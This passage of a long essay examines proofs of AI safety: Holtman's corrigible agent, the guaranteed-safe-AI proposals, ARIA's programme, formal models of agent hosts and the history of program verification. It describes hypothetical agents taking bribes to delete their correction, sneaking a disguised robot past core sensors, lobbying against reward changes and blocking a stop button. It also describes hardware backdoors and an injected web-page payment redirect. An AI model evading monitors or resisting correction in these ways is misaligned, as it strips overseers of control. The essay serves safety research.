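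The design also needs separate parts for predicting and planning. Holtman notes that an agent that learns its policy directly, starting from random values, is unlikely to satisfy S2 exactly at the start. A language model has no line of code where a designer could write the zero, so S1 and S2 would be claims about what its training had produced.

### A core that can break

The proofs hold for every environment, which gives Holtman an advantage over bridge designers, who have to estimate winds and traffic before they can prove anything. The one exception concerns the compute core, the computer that runs the agent. It lies outside the world state ipx, so no event in the formal model can alter it. Holtman calls such a core "Platonic". A real core can lose power or catch fire, and the agent's own robots could rewire it.

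*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman 2020, first published in 2019) had placed the reward function inside the world, where events could change it. Holtman uses two imaginary animals to show what can then go wrong. An unstoppable weasel chews the wiring and scrambles the reward function, and no design can prevent this. A cat offers the agent free petrol cars if the agent deletes its own correction. In simulations, the agent refused four cars but accepted six. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function, the agent refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006, which fits each car being worth 2 points.

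A much larger penalty would make the agent harder to bribe but easier to blackmail, because it would give in to even an implausible threat to its reward function. It might also spend heavily on protection from meteorites. Holtman concludes that no agent can be corrigible in every possible universe, so any proof of corrigibility needs an axiom about what the universe contains.

In the later paper, Holtman describes two ways to narrow the gap between a formal model and a machine. One is to make the model more realistic, as he did when he replaced perfect knowledge with learned predictions and limited memory. The other is to build the machine and its surroundings so that the axioms stay nearly true.

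Bridge designers do the latter with safety factors. They simulate the bridge in many kinds of weather and traffic, and require the force on every piece of steel to stay below its strength divided by, say, 3. A beam that breaks at 300 tonnes may then carry at most 100 tonnes in any simulation. The margin has to cover variation in the steel, for which the manufacturer has good figures. It also has to cover storms worse than any on record, and oscillations in the wind, which are very hard to predict.

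Holtman puts the agent's core in its own building, surrounded by five metres of mostly empty space. Sensors on the core detect anything that enters this zone. They alert people and signal the agent, whose reward function then subtracts a penalty.

The agent might want to enter because its reward depends on a count of finished cars, and by tampering with the core it could make that count as high as it liked. Holtman therefore caps the reward for production at about twice the output he expects, and makes the penalty large enough to cancel everything the agent could gain up to the cap. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, works through a similar scheme for a paperclip factory:

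- With a cap of 5,000 points per step and γ = 0.9, the agent can never collect more than 5,000 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 50,000 points.
- He suggests a penalty of 200 times the maximum, which here is 10 million points.
- If the agent expects to get past the sensors with 99% probability, the expected penalty is 1% of 10 million, or 100,000 points. That is twice the most it could gain.

An unlimited penalty would be a mistake because, as the meteorite example suggests, the agent would stop making anything and only guard the core, possibly against people who never intended to go near it.

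In case the agent finds a way to fool the sensors, Holtman suggests a decoy button inside the factory, with the same kind of sensors around it and a large reward for pressing it undetected. Pressing it shuts the agent down. An agent that has learned to evade the sensors should try the decoy first.

### The robot with pink polka dots

All this depends on the agent expecting the penalty. Holtman imagines an agent that considers painting pink polka dots on one of its robots and sending it into the core building to falsify the car count. The learning system has no record of a spotted robot in that building and wrongly predicts that the sensors have only a 0.027% chance per step of triggering the penalty. Even if the penalty were 200 times the possible gain, the expected penalty for each step inside would be only 200 × 0.027% = 5.4% of that gain, so the plan would look worthwhile to the agent.

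The agent carries it out. The tampering corrupts its software, S2 stops being true, and the factory explodes. The proof contained no mistake, and C1 and C2 were true of the model the agent used for planning. The proof's conclusion failed because a bad prediction led to damage that is impossible in the formal model.

Holtman thinks this sequence very unlikely. The radar would detect the robot as soon as it entered, and a normal learning system would correct itself, so he has to stipulate that this one doesn't correct itself in time. Engineers could also simulate thousands of intrusions in advance, because the physics of a robot approaching a radar is simple. He finds it harder to assess a case in which the agent speeds up the factory's machines without foreseeing that this will make them explode twenty minutes later. Nothing touches the core in that case. The danger comes from feedback that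 simulations may not reproduce, as with a bridge that sways in the wind. An agent that deals with people is even harder to simulate.

Somebody therefore has to decide whether five metres is enough and whether the remaining risk of an explosion is acceptable. Holtman leaves both decisions to what he calls a safety culture, the written and unwritten rules a profession uses to make such choices when science can't settle them. The rules for bridges specify which simulations and tests an engineer must run and where she may rely on judgement. Such rules also reflect a society's values. Car designers, for example, accept more deaths per kilometre than aircraft designers do. Holtman proposes no figures for advanced AI, because he thinks an academic paper should not prescribe a solution its methods can't support. He expects existing industries to extend their own rules to AI.

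That seems right as a description of how engineers work, but a safety culture needs experience. Bridge designers can learn from a long record of bridges, including ones that fell down, and Holtman notes that safety cultures sometimes change because earlier practices led to disasters. Designers of advanced agents may not get the chance to try again after a disaster.

### Harm that S1 and S2 permit

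Even with a perfect core and both properties true, the agent can lobby. Holtman shows this with a second version of the car factory. If people send the new reward function and petrol cars keep appearing for three steps, they assume the system is faulty and destroy the machines that make petrol cars.

Holtman's agent would never provoke this attack, because it switches to electric cars as soon as the new function arrives. But by S1, it plans as if its current function were permanent. An agent that was going to build petrol cars for ever would expect the attack to follow the change of function, so it would try to delay the change. Holtman's agent therefore does the same.

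In the simulations, the agent lobbied when L was between 0.4 and 0.8, but not when L was 0.3 or below, or 1 or above. A more powerful agent has less reason to start early because, in the future it imagines, it could hold off the attack later. Holtman finds this encouraging, though the result is about one very simple world. The lobbying follows from S1, so a better proof of S1 would not remove it. In terms of the three questions about a counterexample, the problem is that S1 misstates what people want.

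The agent also invests badly because it ignores coming changes to its reward function. In another simulation, it stops production at step 6 to build machines that make 16 petrol cars per step instead of 10. The new reward function takes effect immediately afterwards, and the agent never uses the machines. Holtman compares the agent to a government agency that keeps granting subsidies until the day a new policy ends them, even though its staff know the subsidies don't work. He calls this bureaucratic blindness and considers it mostly desirable, since officials who ignore a coming change don't spend time fighting it.

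The agent may also neglect things that people will need later, which is less desirable. When the machines for electric cars were going to break at step 10 unless the agent maintained them at step 3, it let them break. Holtman fixes this by adding to the first reward function a penalty of 10,000 points that applies whenever the factory could no longer earn at least 5 points under the second one. The agent then did the maintenance. But this protects only the abilities that somebody thought to list, so a factory that might later have to make paperclips needs another penalty.

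S2 also leaves the terminal itself unprotected. The agent is indifferent to the signals inside its core, but the terminal's metal is part of x and may be useful as spare parts. Holtman later suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a supply of scrap nearby that is easier to get. Finally, people can misuse a terminal that works perfectly. If they change their minds and send the petrol function again, the agent will go back to making petrol cars, as designed.

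### Planning in a world that is deliberately wrong

In the 2021 paper, Holtman calls his earlier construction "more opaque" and obtains the same behaviour without the correction. The new agent uses what he calls counterfactual planning. It still learns to predict the real world, but it plans in an altered copy, the planning world. There, the reward function in force at the start scores every later step, whatever input the terminal receives. The agent works out the best action in the planning world, then takes that action in the real one.

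Suppose an agent can either make 10 paperclips or type in a new reward function that gives 10^10000 points per step. If it plans with accurate predictions and no correction, it expects making paperclips to earn 10 points now and about 10 in the next step, and typing in the new function to earn nothing now and 10^10000 in the next step. It types in the new function, and it would fight people for even a 1% chance of reaching the terminal. In the altered planning world, typing in the new function earns nothing now and doesn't affect how later steps are scored. The agent would only lose 10 paperclips by typing it in, so it makes the paperclips.

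This revision of the design makes the property easier to prove. Proving S1 used to require induction, but S1 is now close to a description of the program. The agent also has no pair of estimates that must cancel, so an error in estimating the old function's worth can't make changing it advantageous. But the lobbying in the second car factory remains, because the new agent behaves exactly like the old one.

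Holtman uses the same technique for three mechanisms that stop an agent: a button, a time limit, and a limit on the total reward the agent expects, meant to catch an agent whose power is growing too fast. None of them works in the planning world, so the agent has no direct reason to disable them, but it may still have an indirect one. For example, it might predict that people would help to make paperclips if it threatened to kill them, and that the threat would work better if it first blocked their way to the button. The limit on expected reward might stop the agent before it made the threat, but Holtman accepts that it might not.

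Holtman also has no general solution for an agent that builds other agents. Such an agent has no more reason to give them a stop button than the agent in the last section had to make its building machinery obey one. In his 2019 paper, Holtman claimed that his design met all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements, including the one about building other agents. But for that requirement he assumed that a capable agent would prefer to build agents it could stop, because it might need them for something else later. His own example of a second agent that makes only petrol engines casts doubt on this assumption. The new reward function penalises finished petrol cars but not engines, so the main agent has no reason to ensure it can stop the engine line. By 2021 Holtman described the general problem of stopping such agents in an emergency as unsolved.

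## Proposals to prove that advanced AI is safe

Holtman proved how one kind of agent treats changes to its reward function, and left the factory, the sensors and the customers to engineers' judgement. Two well-known proposals aim for proofs about how an AI system affects the world around it.

### Machines that demand a proof

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that computers, robots and laboratory machines refuse to run any program that doesn't come with a proof that it obeys certain rules. The proposal builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1998. The supplier attaches a proof to a program, and the user's computer checks the proof before it runs the program. The user doesn't have to trust the supplier, even if it is a hostile AI system, because a faulty proof fails the check and even a very intelligent system cannot prove a false theorem.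 The checker can be small enough for people to read. One that covers all of mainstream mathematics has about 300 lines.

For a machine that makes DNA, the scheme would work like this:

1. People write the rule the machine must obey, perhaps with help from AI.
2. An AI system writes the control program, along with a proof that the program obeys the rule.
3. Secure hardware inside the machine checks the proof, and the machine won't run the program if the check fails.
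4. A separate set of rules, which Tegmark and Omohundro call a meta-contract, determines who may change the rule, for example by a specified vote.

They would put similar checks in chip factories, data centres and drones, so that a terrorist trying to make and spread a virus would face a check at every stage.

In Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, a neural network would learn how to do a task, and AI would then turn what it had learned into ordinary code that can be verified. They consider neural networks themselves too messy to verify, and verifiers still handle only networks far smaller than a language model. They argue that using ordinary code need not make the system slower, because the advantage of neural networks is in learning rather than in running. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example, in which software extracted a network's method for adding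 numbers as a Python program. The researchers then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an AI system may need human-level intelligence before it can express all its own knowledge as code, which some researchers would consider too late.

In their subtitle, Tegmark and Omohundro call this "the only path to controllable AGI". Their argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every case the axioms allow can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AGI may find it. But when there is no proof, the theorem only shows that the axioms allow a violation, which may be impossible in the real system. For example, the robot vacuum's axioms allowed its battery to run flat behind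 a closed door, but this couldn't happen in a home without doors. The argument works for a computer with a finite number of states and a complete description, because someone could in principle check every state, but nobody has such a description of the computer's surroundings.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of methods that includes Tegmark and Omohundro's. All of them have three parts:

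- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification says which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces evidence, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The world model therefore supplies the axioms, and the specification is the property to be proved. The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands, provided the verifier can establish that its outputs are acceptable. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than an absolute assurance.

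Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
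| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a sound limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, which can state after a limited time how much it has left unchecked. The world model and the safety specification matter just as much. If a level 10 proof uses a level 1 world model, a simulator whose workings nobody can inspect, the proof holds only for the simulator. A single system can mix levels, with strict models of its sensors and looser ones of the people it deals with.

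The two proposals have different ways of checking their axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro mostly need axioms about hardware, for example, that a chip matches its formal model and that its sensors are accurate. They suggest comparing several sensors and building devices that detect tampering. Dalrymple and colleagues would have experts audit the world model, or test whether a learned model gives serious weight to the theories that scientists have proposed. For some physical systems, they hope to prove that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. They also want monitors to check the assumptions while the system operates.

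### ARIA's programme

The largest project described here to build such tools is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple was its first programme director, and ARIA named the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as scientific director. The programme's Technical Area 1 develops software for checking proofs and for helping people write and review world models and specifications. Technical Area 2 was going to develop the machine learning that the method needs.

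For Technical Area 2, ARIA (2025) offered one organisation a grant of £18 million, with a deadline of 1 October 2025. It had already funded a handful of teams to prepare proposals. It then cancelled the whole area. In an interview with ARIA (2025) that November, the programme's leader said he had thought it more likely than not that he would select no team. A dedicated research team seemed much less valuable to him than it had at the start, because he now expected many of the necessary capabilities to "come online soon by default". He based this expectation on a trend across the last four or five leading models.

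ARIA moved its effort to Technical Area 1, and Nora Ammann became programme director. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, and the programme still has to turn its tools into "open, usable infrastructure". These are cautious choices, since chip designers already use formal methods routinely. The published plans describe tools for making guarantees, but do not show that anyone can yet guarantee the safety of a general AI system.

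The forecast behind the cancellation looks reasonable for proofs, because language models have quickly become better at writing them. But most objections to these proposals concern the world model and the specification, and better provers help less with those.

### How accurate must the world model be?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of rules for real-world physics, chemistry or biology. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in the onboard software, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions.

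Biology is harder still. Dickson thinks the only way to predict precisely what a new virus will do to a person is to simulate both for years. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a person would also require accurate starting data, and a multi-year project at Google had mapped only about a millionth of a human brain. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds estimates that such proofs would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

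One reply to Dickson's objection is to prove something narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine could check each order against a list, and proving that it always rejects a match requires no model of the human body. This answers the objection for known pathogens, but not for a new virus, which would not be on the list. Tegmark and Omohundro had asked for AI that designs only molecules that are "provably safe for humans", and Dickson's objection to that broader goal seems right.

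A proof also doesn't have to simulate every moment. The invariant for the water tank covered runs of any length, but nobody knows a comparable invariant for a human body exposed to an arbitrary virus.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty. Suppose it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, given that it has been right so far. If a proof shows that the system is safe in the model for n steps, the real system is safe for all n steps with probability at least

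```
(1 − ε)ⁿ
```

If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of error, the chance that every step is correct is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. To reach 99% for 1,000 steps, the error rate per step has to be about one in 100,000.

This makes the guarantee's weak point explicit, but someone still has to establish ε, and it must hold for the actions the AI system will actually choose. A system that searches for the best plan according to a world model will tend to find plans whose dangers the model misses. Holtman's agent sent in the spotted robot because it underestimated the risk. An error rate measured on ordinary actions could therefore be much too low.

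Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That doesn't quite follow, because a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might choose, while an attacker only needs to predict the result of one plan that works. An AI system could also have an accurate world model that people can't read.

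Proponents lastly reply that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true and a good reason to write one, but it doesn't show that anyone can make the assumptions accurate enough for a guarantee.

Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI will overcome many of these difficulties. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but doubts that it will help as much with modelling. Experts have already spent millions of hours modelling physics and biology, and he thinks that adding many AI workers of human ability may not be enough. If the method needs superintelligence, it will arrive too late to prevent the dangers it was meant to address. The recent progress in proof-writing doesn't settle this disagreement, which is about modelling.

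### Defining harm

A specification might require that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, such as whether the reader has an allergy. The specification could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. Researchers used a similar requirement for aircraft programs whose beliefs they could read from a list, but nobody has a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network.

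The word "harm" is also vague. If a surgeon amputates an infected leg to save a patient's life, the patient is worse off than before the operation but better off than without it. The operation is therefore harmful if harm means leaving someone worse off than before, but not if it means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a measurable substitute which works in normal situations may fail once a system optimises for it. For example, if the specification limits the number of complaints, a capable system could satisfy it by making complaints hard to file.

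Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several ways to address this problem. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed formal definitions of harm and causation. AI could search for cases, like the amputation, in which two candidate definitions conflict, so that people can choose between them. Designers could also use a property stricter than safety requires, or define safety for a whole system when they can't define correct behaviour for each part. For example, "the car hits nobody" is easier to formalise than "the camera software recognises every pedestrian". Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal objective. That is a fair reply to anyone who prefers another approach, but the definition is still missing.

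Tegmark and Omohundro would start with properties that are easy to state, such as "nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials". They expect large benefits from these even if nobody ever formalises "don't harm humans". This is probably the best answer to the objection that harm is hard to formalise, although such properties leave out much of what people fear from advanced AI.

### Is this the machine in the proof?

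Suppose a manufacturer supplies a valid proof that its DNA machine cannot make smallpox. Customers can check the proof, but Dickson asks how they would know that the proof applies to the machine they received. Someone would have to take the machine apart and compare every wire and transistor with the design, then keep inspecting it in case anyone changed it. A person who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine it runs on, and Dickson doubts that leading AI companies would let outsiders inspect it.

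Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which someone adds a hidden capacitor to a chip, and a rare instruction gradually charges it until it opens a back door. A proof about the official design would still be valid, because the design doesn't include the capacitor. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware.

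The proposed defence is to protect the factory, track each device after it leaves, and fit it with sensors that detect tampering. When they do, the device erases its cryptographic keys so the intruder can't use it to impersonate a trusted machine. An attacker could still disable the device by triggering the sensors on purpose.

Tegmark and Omohundro would like a proof that a device detects every physically possible attack, but they list both this and trustworthy sensors as open problems. Such a proof would need axioms about the sensors and what attackers can do, so Dickson seems right that physical guarantees will always need inspection. But engineers already combine proofs with inspection, and a guarantee that depends on a sealed and inspected chip can still be useful.

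### A power grid and a general assistant

How much these objections matter depends on the system. Take a controller for a small power grid, with one power station and one town. The controller reads the town's demand once a minute and moves the station's output steadily to that figure over the next minute. The property is that supply and demand never differ by more than 2 megawatts. The world model has three axioms:

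- Demand changes at a rate of at most 2 megawatts per minute.
- The station can change its output by up to 3 megawatts per minute and does as the controller tells it.
- The meter is accurate.

Suppose supply and demand start equal. The proof uses the invariant that the gap is at most 2 megawatts at every reading. The station can close this gap within a minute, so by the next reading its output equals demand at the previous reading. Demand has moved by at most 2 megawatts since then, so the new gap is also at most 2. The limit also holds between readings. After a fraction t of the minute, at most 2 × (1 − t) megawatts of the old gap remain and demand has moved by at most 2 × t, so the gap never exceeds 2.

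This world model includes thousands of people without predicting what any of them will do. It allows every pattern of behaviour that keeps total demand within the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this technique, which they call nondeterminism, for modelling people. An engineer can check the limit against years of meter readings, and a monitor can detect when demand exceeds it.

The axiom will fail if a steelworks that uses 20 megawatts suddenly shuts down. The engineer then has to change the axiom to allow for such jumps and add something to the design, such as a large battery. A real grid has many stations and power lines, so the proof would be far longer. Somebody must still inspect the meters and protect them from attackers. But the property can be measured, the axioms can be tested, and the controller can be a neural network if ordinary software blocks any command the proof doesn't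 allow.

For a general assistant that answers questions, writes code and sends emails, the property to prove might be that nobody comes to harm because of what it does. If the world model allows readers to react in any way, the property fails for every reply, since a reader could respond even to a bread recipe by hurting someone. An axiom that readers act sensibly makes the proof easier, but it is false of some readers and nobody can check it for millions of them. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both understandable and highly accurate, and remark that such a model would amount to an AGI.

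The assistant's code raises a similar problem. A proof that a program sorts a list correctly can rely on just the program and the rules of its language. A proof that a program never damages any other system on the internet would need a description of all those systems, including their undiscovered flaws. All three objections therefore apply to the assistant almost as strongly.

### Proofs about the software around a language model

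Even the critics see a use for more modest proofs. Dickson expects verified code to help protect infrastructure such as power plants, and Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to build verified software, though not as a substitute for work on AI safety. The ordinary software that connects an assistant's language model to tools, files and other agents is much easier to reason about than the model itself.

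*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) describes agentic AI systems mathematically. A program called the host agent receives a request and uses its language model to split it into smaller tasks. The tasks form a graph, in which an arrow from one task to another means that the first must finish before the second starts. The host agent then sends each task to a suitable tool or agent. If a user asks it to invest $1,000, for example, one agent might gather market data, another calculate the risk and a third make the investment.

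Allegrini and colleagues state 30 properties in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. One of them, slightly simplified, is

```
AG( the host sends out task i  →  every parent of task i is completed )
```

A means "in every possible run" and G means "at every moment". The parents of a task are the tasks with arrows leading to it. The property follows from three axioms about how the host handles tasks:

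1. A task becomes ready only when all its parents are completed.
2. The host sends out a task only when it is ready, or to repeat or reassign an earlier attempt that failed.
3. A completed task stays completed.

When the host first sends out a task, the task has become ready, so by axiom 1 its parents are completed by then. By axiom 3 they stay completed, including at every later attempt.

Axiom 3 is easy to overlook. Allegrini and colleagues include properties that make errors and cancellations permanent, but none that makes completion permanent, although they treat it as an end state. If a programmer later lets the host reopen the risk calculation when prices change, axiom 3 becomes false. The host could then send out the investment while the new calculation is still running.

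Allegrini and colleagues base their formal models on the specifications and reference implementations of two communication protocols, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent. They list the models and the properties as their contributions, but not a check of the axioms on a deployed system. An engineer who wanted to apply the result would have to read the host's code, try to make it send out a task too early, and monitor it in use. The monitor would be simple, because the host can record the state of every parent whenever it sends out a task.

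Some of the other properties depend on outside systems. For example, the property that every request eventually gets a response fails if the host waits forever for a crashed tool. The designer can fix this with a time limit, after which the host reports an error.

The guarantee about parents also depends on the graph. In Allegrini and colleagues' example, the investment will not happen before the planning agent has calculated the risk. But the language model draws the graph, and if it leaves out the arrow between those two tasks, the host can invest first without violating the formula. Ordinary code could add the arrow to every graph that contains an investment, so that the arrow is there by construction.

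None of this shows that the risk calculation is correct, or stops an attacker from hiding an instruction in a web page that causes the investment agent to send the money to the wrong account. To prevent such a transfer, the designer could have ordinary code check the account against a fixed list of approved accounts before every payment. As long as the attacker can't change the list or bypass the check, a transfer to an unlisted account fails, whatever the language model outputs.

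## Compared with models fitted to observations

Suppose a company's assistant reads invoices and asks the bank to pay them, and the company keeps a list of approved accounts. An engineer could run the assistant many times and estimate how often it asks to pay an account that is not on the list. Or she could put a filter between the assistant and the bank, and prove that the filter blocks every such request.

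### One assistant, two methods

For the first method, she gives the assistant 10,000 test invoices and counts the forbidden requests.

| Pages in the invoice | Test runs | Forbidden requests | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 8 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 3,000 | 9 | 0.3% |

The rate of forbidden requests per invoice looks like 0.1% times the number of pages. This formula is an empirical model because she fitted it to observations. If the company receives 50,000 two-page invoices a month, the formula predicts about 100 forbidden requests. She saw only 20 such requests in the tests, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 60 to 155.

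For longer invoices she has to extrapolate. The formula gives 1% for ten pages, which may be right. For 2,000 pages it gives 200%, which is impossible, so it must fail above some page count, but the data don't show which. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, quotes the physicist Eugene Wigner: "Every empirical law has the disquieting quality that one does not know its limitations."

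The second method needs four axioms:

1. Every request from the assistant to the bank goes through the filter.
2. The filter forwards a request only if the account number it reads is on the list.
3. The bank pays the account whose number the filter read.
4. The company has approved every account on the list.

Suppose a request from the assistant makes the bank pay some account. By axiom 1 the request went through the filter, so by axiom 2 the number the filter read is on the list. By axiom 3 the bank paid the account with that number, and by axiom 4 the company had approved it. So the bank never makes a forbidden payment at the assistant's request.

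This proof does not depend on the number of pages or the language model, so the result holds for a 2,000-page invoice, an invoice written by an attacker, and whatever language model the company installs next year. But it does not show how often the assistant tries to make a forbidden payment, and it does not rule out paying an approved supplier twice.

| | Fitted failure rate | Proof about the filter |
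|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Test runs that resemble real use | Four true axioms and an exact definition of "forbidden" |
| What it gives | An estimate of how often the assistant tries | No forbidden payments, however often the assistant tries |
| A ten-page invoice | An extrapolation | Covered |
| A new language model | The engineer has to test again | Covered, if the axioms are still true |
| How it fails | Real use differs from the tests | An axiom is false |
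| How the failure shows | The count in the log drifts away from the prediction | Perhaps only on the bank statement |

The last row can be a serious disadvantage for the proof. For example, a programmer might give the assistant a second connection to the bank for urgent payments. Axiom 1 would then be false, but the filter's log would look normal because requests sent through the new connection never reach the filter.

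Failures of a proof also tend to come all at once. If a company receives 100 forbidden requests a month, a filter that misses 1% of them at random lets through about one a month, and the company soon notices. If there is instead a 1% chance that the filter has a gap that lets everything through, the expected number is still one a month. But the company will most likely see none for years, and if the gap exists, about 100 will get through in the first month.

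Once a forbidden payment turns up, though, the proof narrows the search for the cause, because at least one of the four axioms must be false if the proof contains no mistake. One more forbidden request in the log helps the engineer much less, since the formula predicted about 100 of them.

Both methods depend on induction in the philosopher's sense of reasoning from what people have observed to what they haven't, not the mathematical induction used in earlier proofs. Paulson repeats Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken that a man feeds every day until he wrings its neck. The engineer takes the same kind of risk when she assumes that the filter's chip will work tomorrow as it did today. However, the proof requires her to generalise about only four things, each of which she can inspect, whereas the failure rate requires her to generalise about everything the assistant might do with any invoice.

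That second kind of generalisation works poorly for software. An experienced driver can judge from a short drive how a car will handle a steep hill or a dirt road. Paulson compares software to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

### Can a proof be about a machine?

Some critics have doubted that proofs can give anybody confidence in a real program. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, put it in their own words, used the result elsewhere and looked for mistakes. This can take years. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later.

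De Millo and colleagues thought that nobody would do this for a proof about a program. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of reasoning with the message "VERIFIED". Nobody would read those lines, so believing them would take blind faith. They also predicted that the message would never appear for a complex real-life program.

The prediction was wrong. Developers have since proved the correctness of most of the CompCert compiler and of seL4, the core of an operating system. The argument about readers is also weaker now, because a proof checker can check the 20,000 lines, and people need to read only the axioms and the property.

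Two of their other points have lasted better. People's wishes for a program start out informal, and the step of translating them into a formal specification can't itself be formal. In *Letter to the Editor* (1979), a programmer with ten years' experience of statistical software took their side. He could not recall a case where a proof would have been useful. He also distinguished bugs in a program from errors in its specification, and a proof can rule out only the bugs.

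A proof can also lead people to drop other safeguards. De Millo and colleagues warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe that a system can't fail leave out the lifeboats. They cite the designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, who made no special provision for handling errors because they expected every program to have a proof. The company with the filter would make the same mistake if it stopped reading its bank statements once it had a proof.

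In June 2021 De Millo and Lipton returned to the subject at an online event billed as a debate. According to *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021), they and the moderator all agreed with one another, and the blogger thought that the points in the 1979 paper had survived. Because no one argued the other side, the event is weak evidence for that view, and the record of verified software since 1979 supports only some of the points.

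Fetzer (1988) objected on different grounds in *Program verification*. He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but can only learn from experience how a running program behaves because it is part of a physical system. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

Ten verification researchers replied in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), calling Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and accusing him of attacking a claim that nobody had made. Fetzer answered that Hoare had made it. *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989) prints the passage usually quoted, in which Hoare calls programming an exact science because pure deduction from a program's text can reveal all the consequences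 of running it.

A few months later the mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out that the quotation had omitted the words "in any given environment" from Hoare's statement about running a program. Those words make the claim conditional. Barwise replied that they don't settle the question, because "environment" can mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them. That is fair, but Hoare's article makes its theorems conditional on the machine anyway, so Fetzer was attacking a stronger claim than the article supports.

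Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, thinks a few lines are enough to refute Fetzer. Every program on every machine satisfies a logically true specification, such as "the program either prints a number or does not", and the proof takes one step. This is a valid counterexample to the claim that no proof can apply to a running program, but such a specification doesn't exclude any behaviour. The specification "the bank never pays an unapproved account" does exclude some behaviour, and a broken machine could do what it excludes. A proof of that property therefore needs at least one axiom about the machine, which logic alone can't establish.

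Fetzer came close to saying this in his reply to the ten researchers. He argued that physical systems allow only relative verification, which is inconclusive, and not the conclusive kind he called absolute. The argument about the filter is a relative verification. The two sides hardly differed about the logic, but they still disagreed about whether an inconclusive guarantee is worth the work.

Most of the replies Barwise reports are about this. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young argued that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the gap hardly matters. John Dobson and Brian Randell held that nobody can prove a program will execute correctly, but that a proof can rule out certain kinds of error. Barwise regards program verification as applied mathematics, with the same limits as the rest of it. He thinks mathematical descriptions of computers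 are better than most, because people built the computers and know how they work.

Barwise was much less confident about a computer's surroundings. A description of the user might have to include what she believes about the program, what she wants from it, and how well she can use a mouse. He considered the solar system easy to describe by comparison. Thirty-five years later, Dickson's objections to proofs about advanced AI also concerned the system's surroundings.

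Paulson concludes that Fetzer's argument succeeds only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary. The people who work on seL4 don't claim this. Gerwin Klein told Paulson that they still test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that the proof doesn't cover, speed and timing, how the system works with other software, and whether the verified functions do what people intended.

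### Do unrealistic assumptions matter?

In his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, the economist Milton Friedman argued that we should judge a theory by how well it predicts what it is meant to explain, not by how realistic its assumptions are. One of his examples is an expert billiard player, whose shots we can predict well by assuming that he solves the equations of motion for the balls, even though he doesn't.

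This is good advice for the fitted failure rate. The engineer needn't believe that each page really adds 0.1% to the risk. If the predicted number of forbidden requests matches the log every month, the formula is good enough for those invoices.

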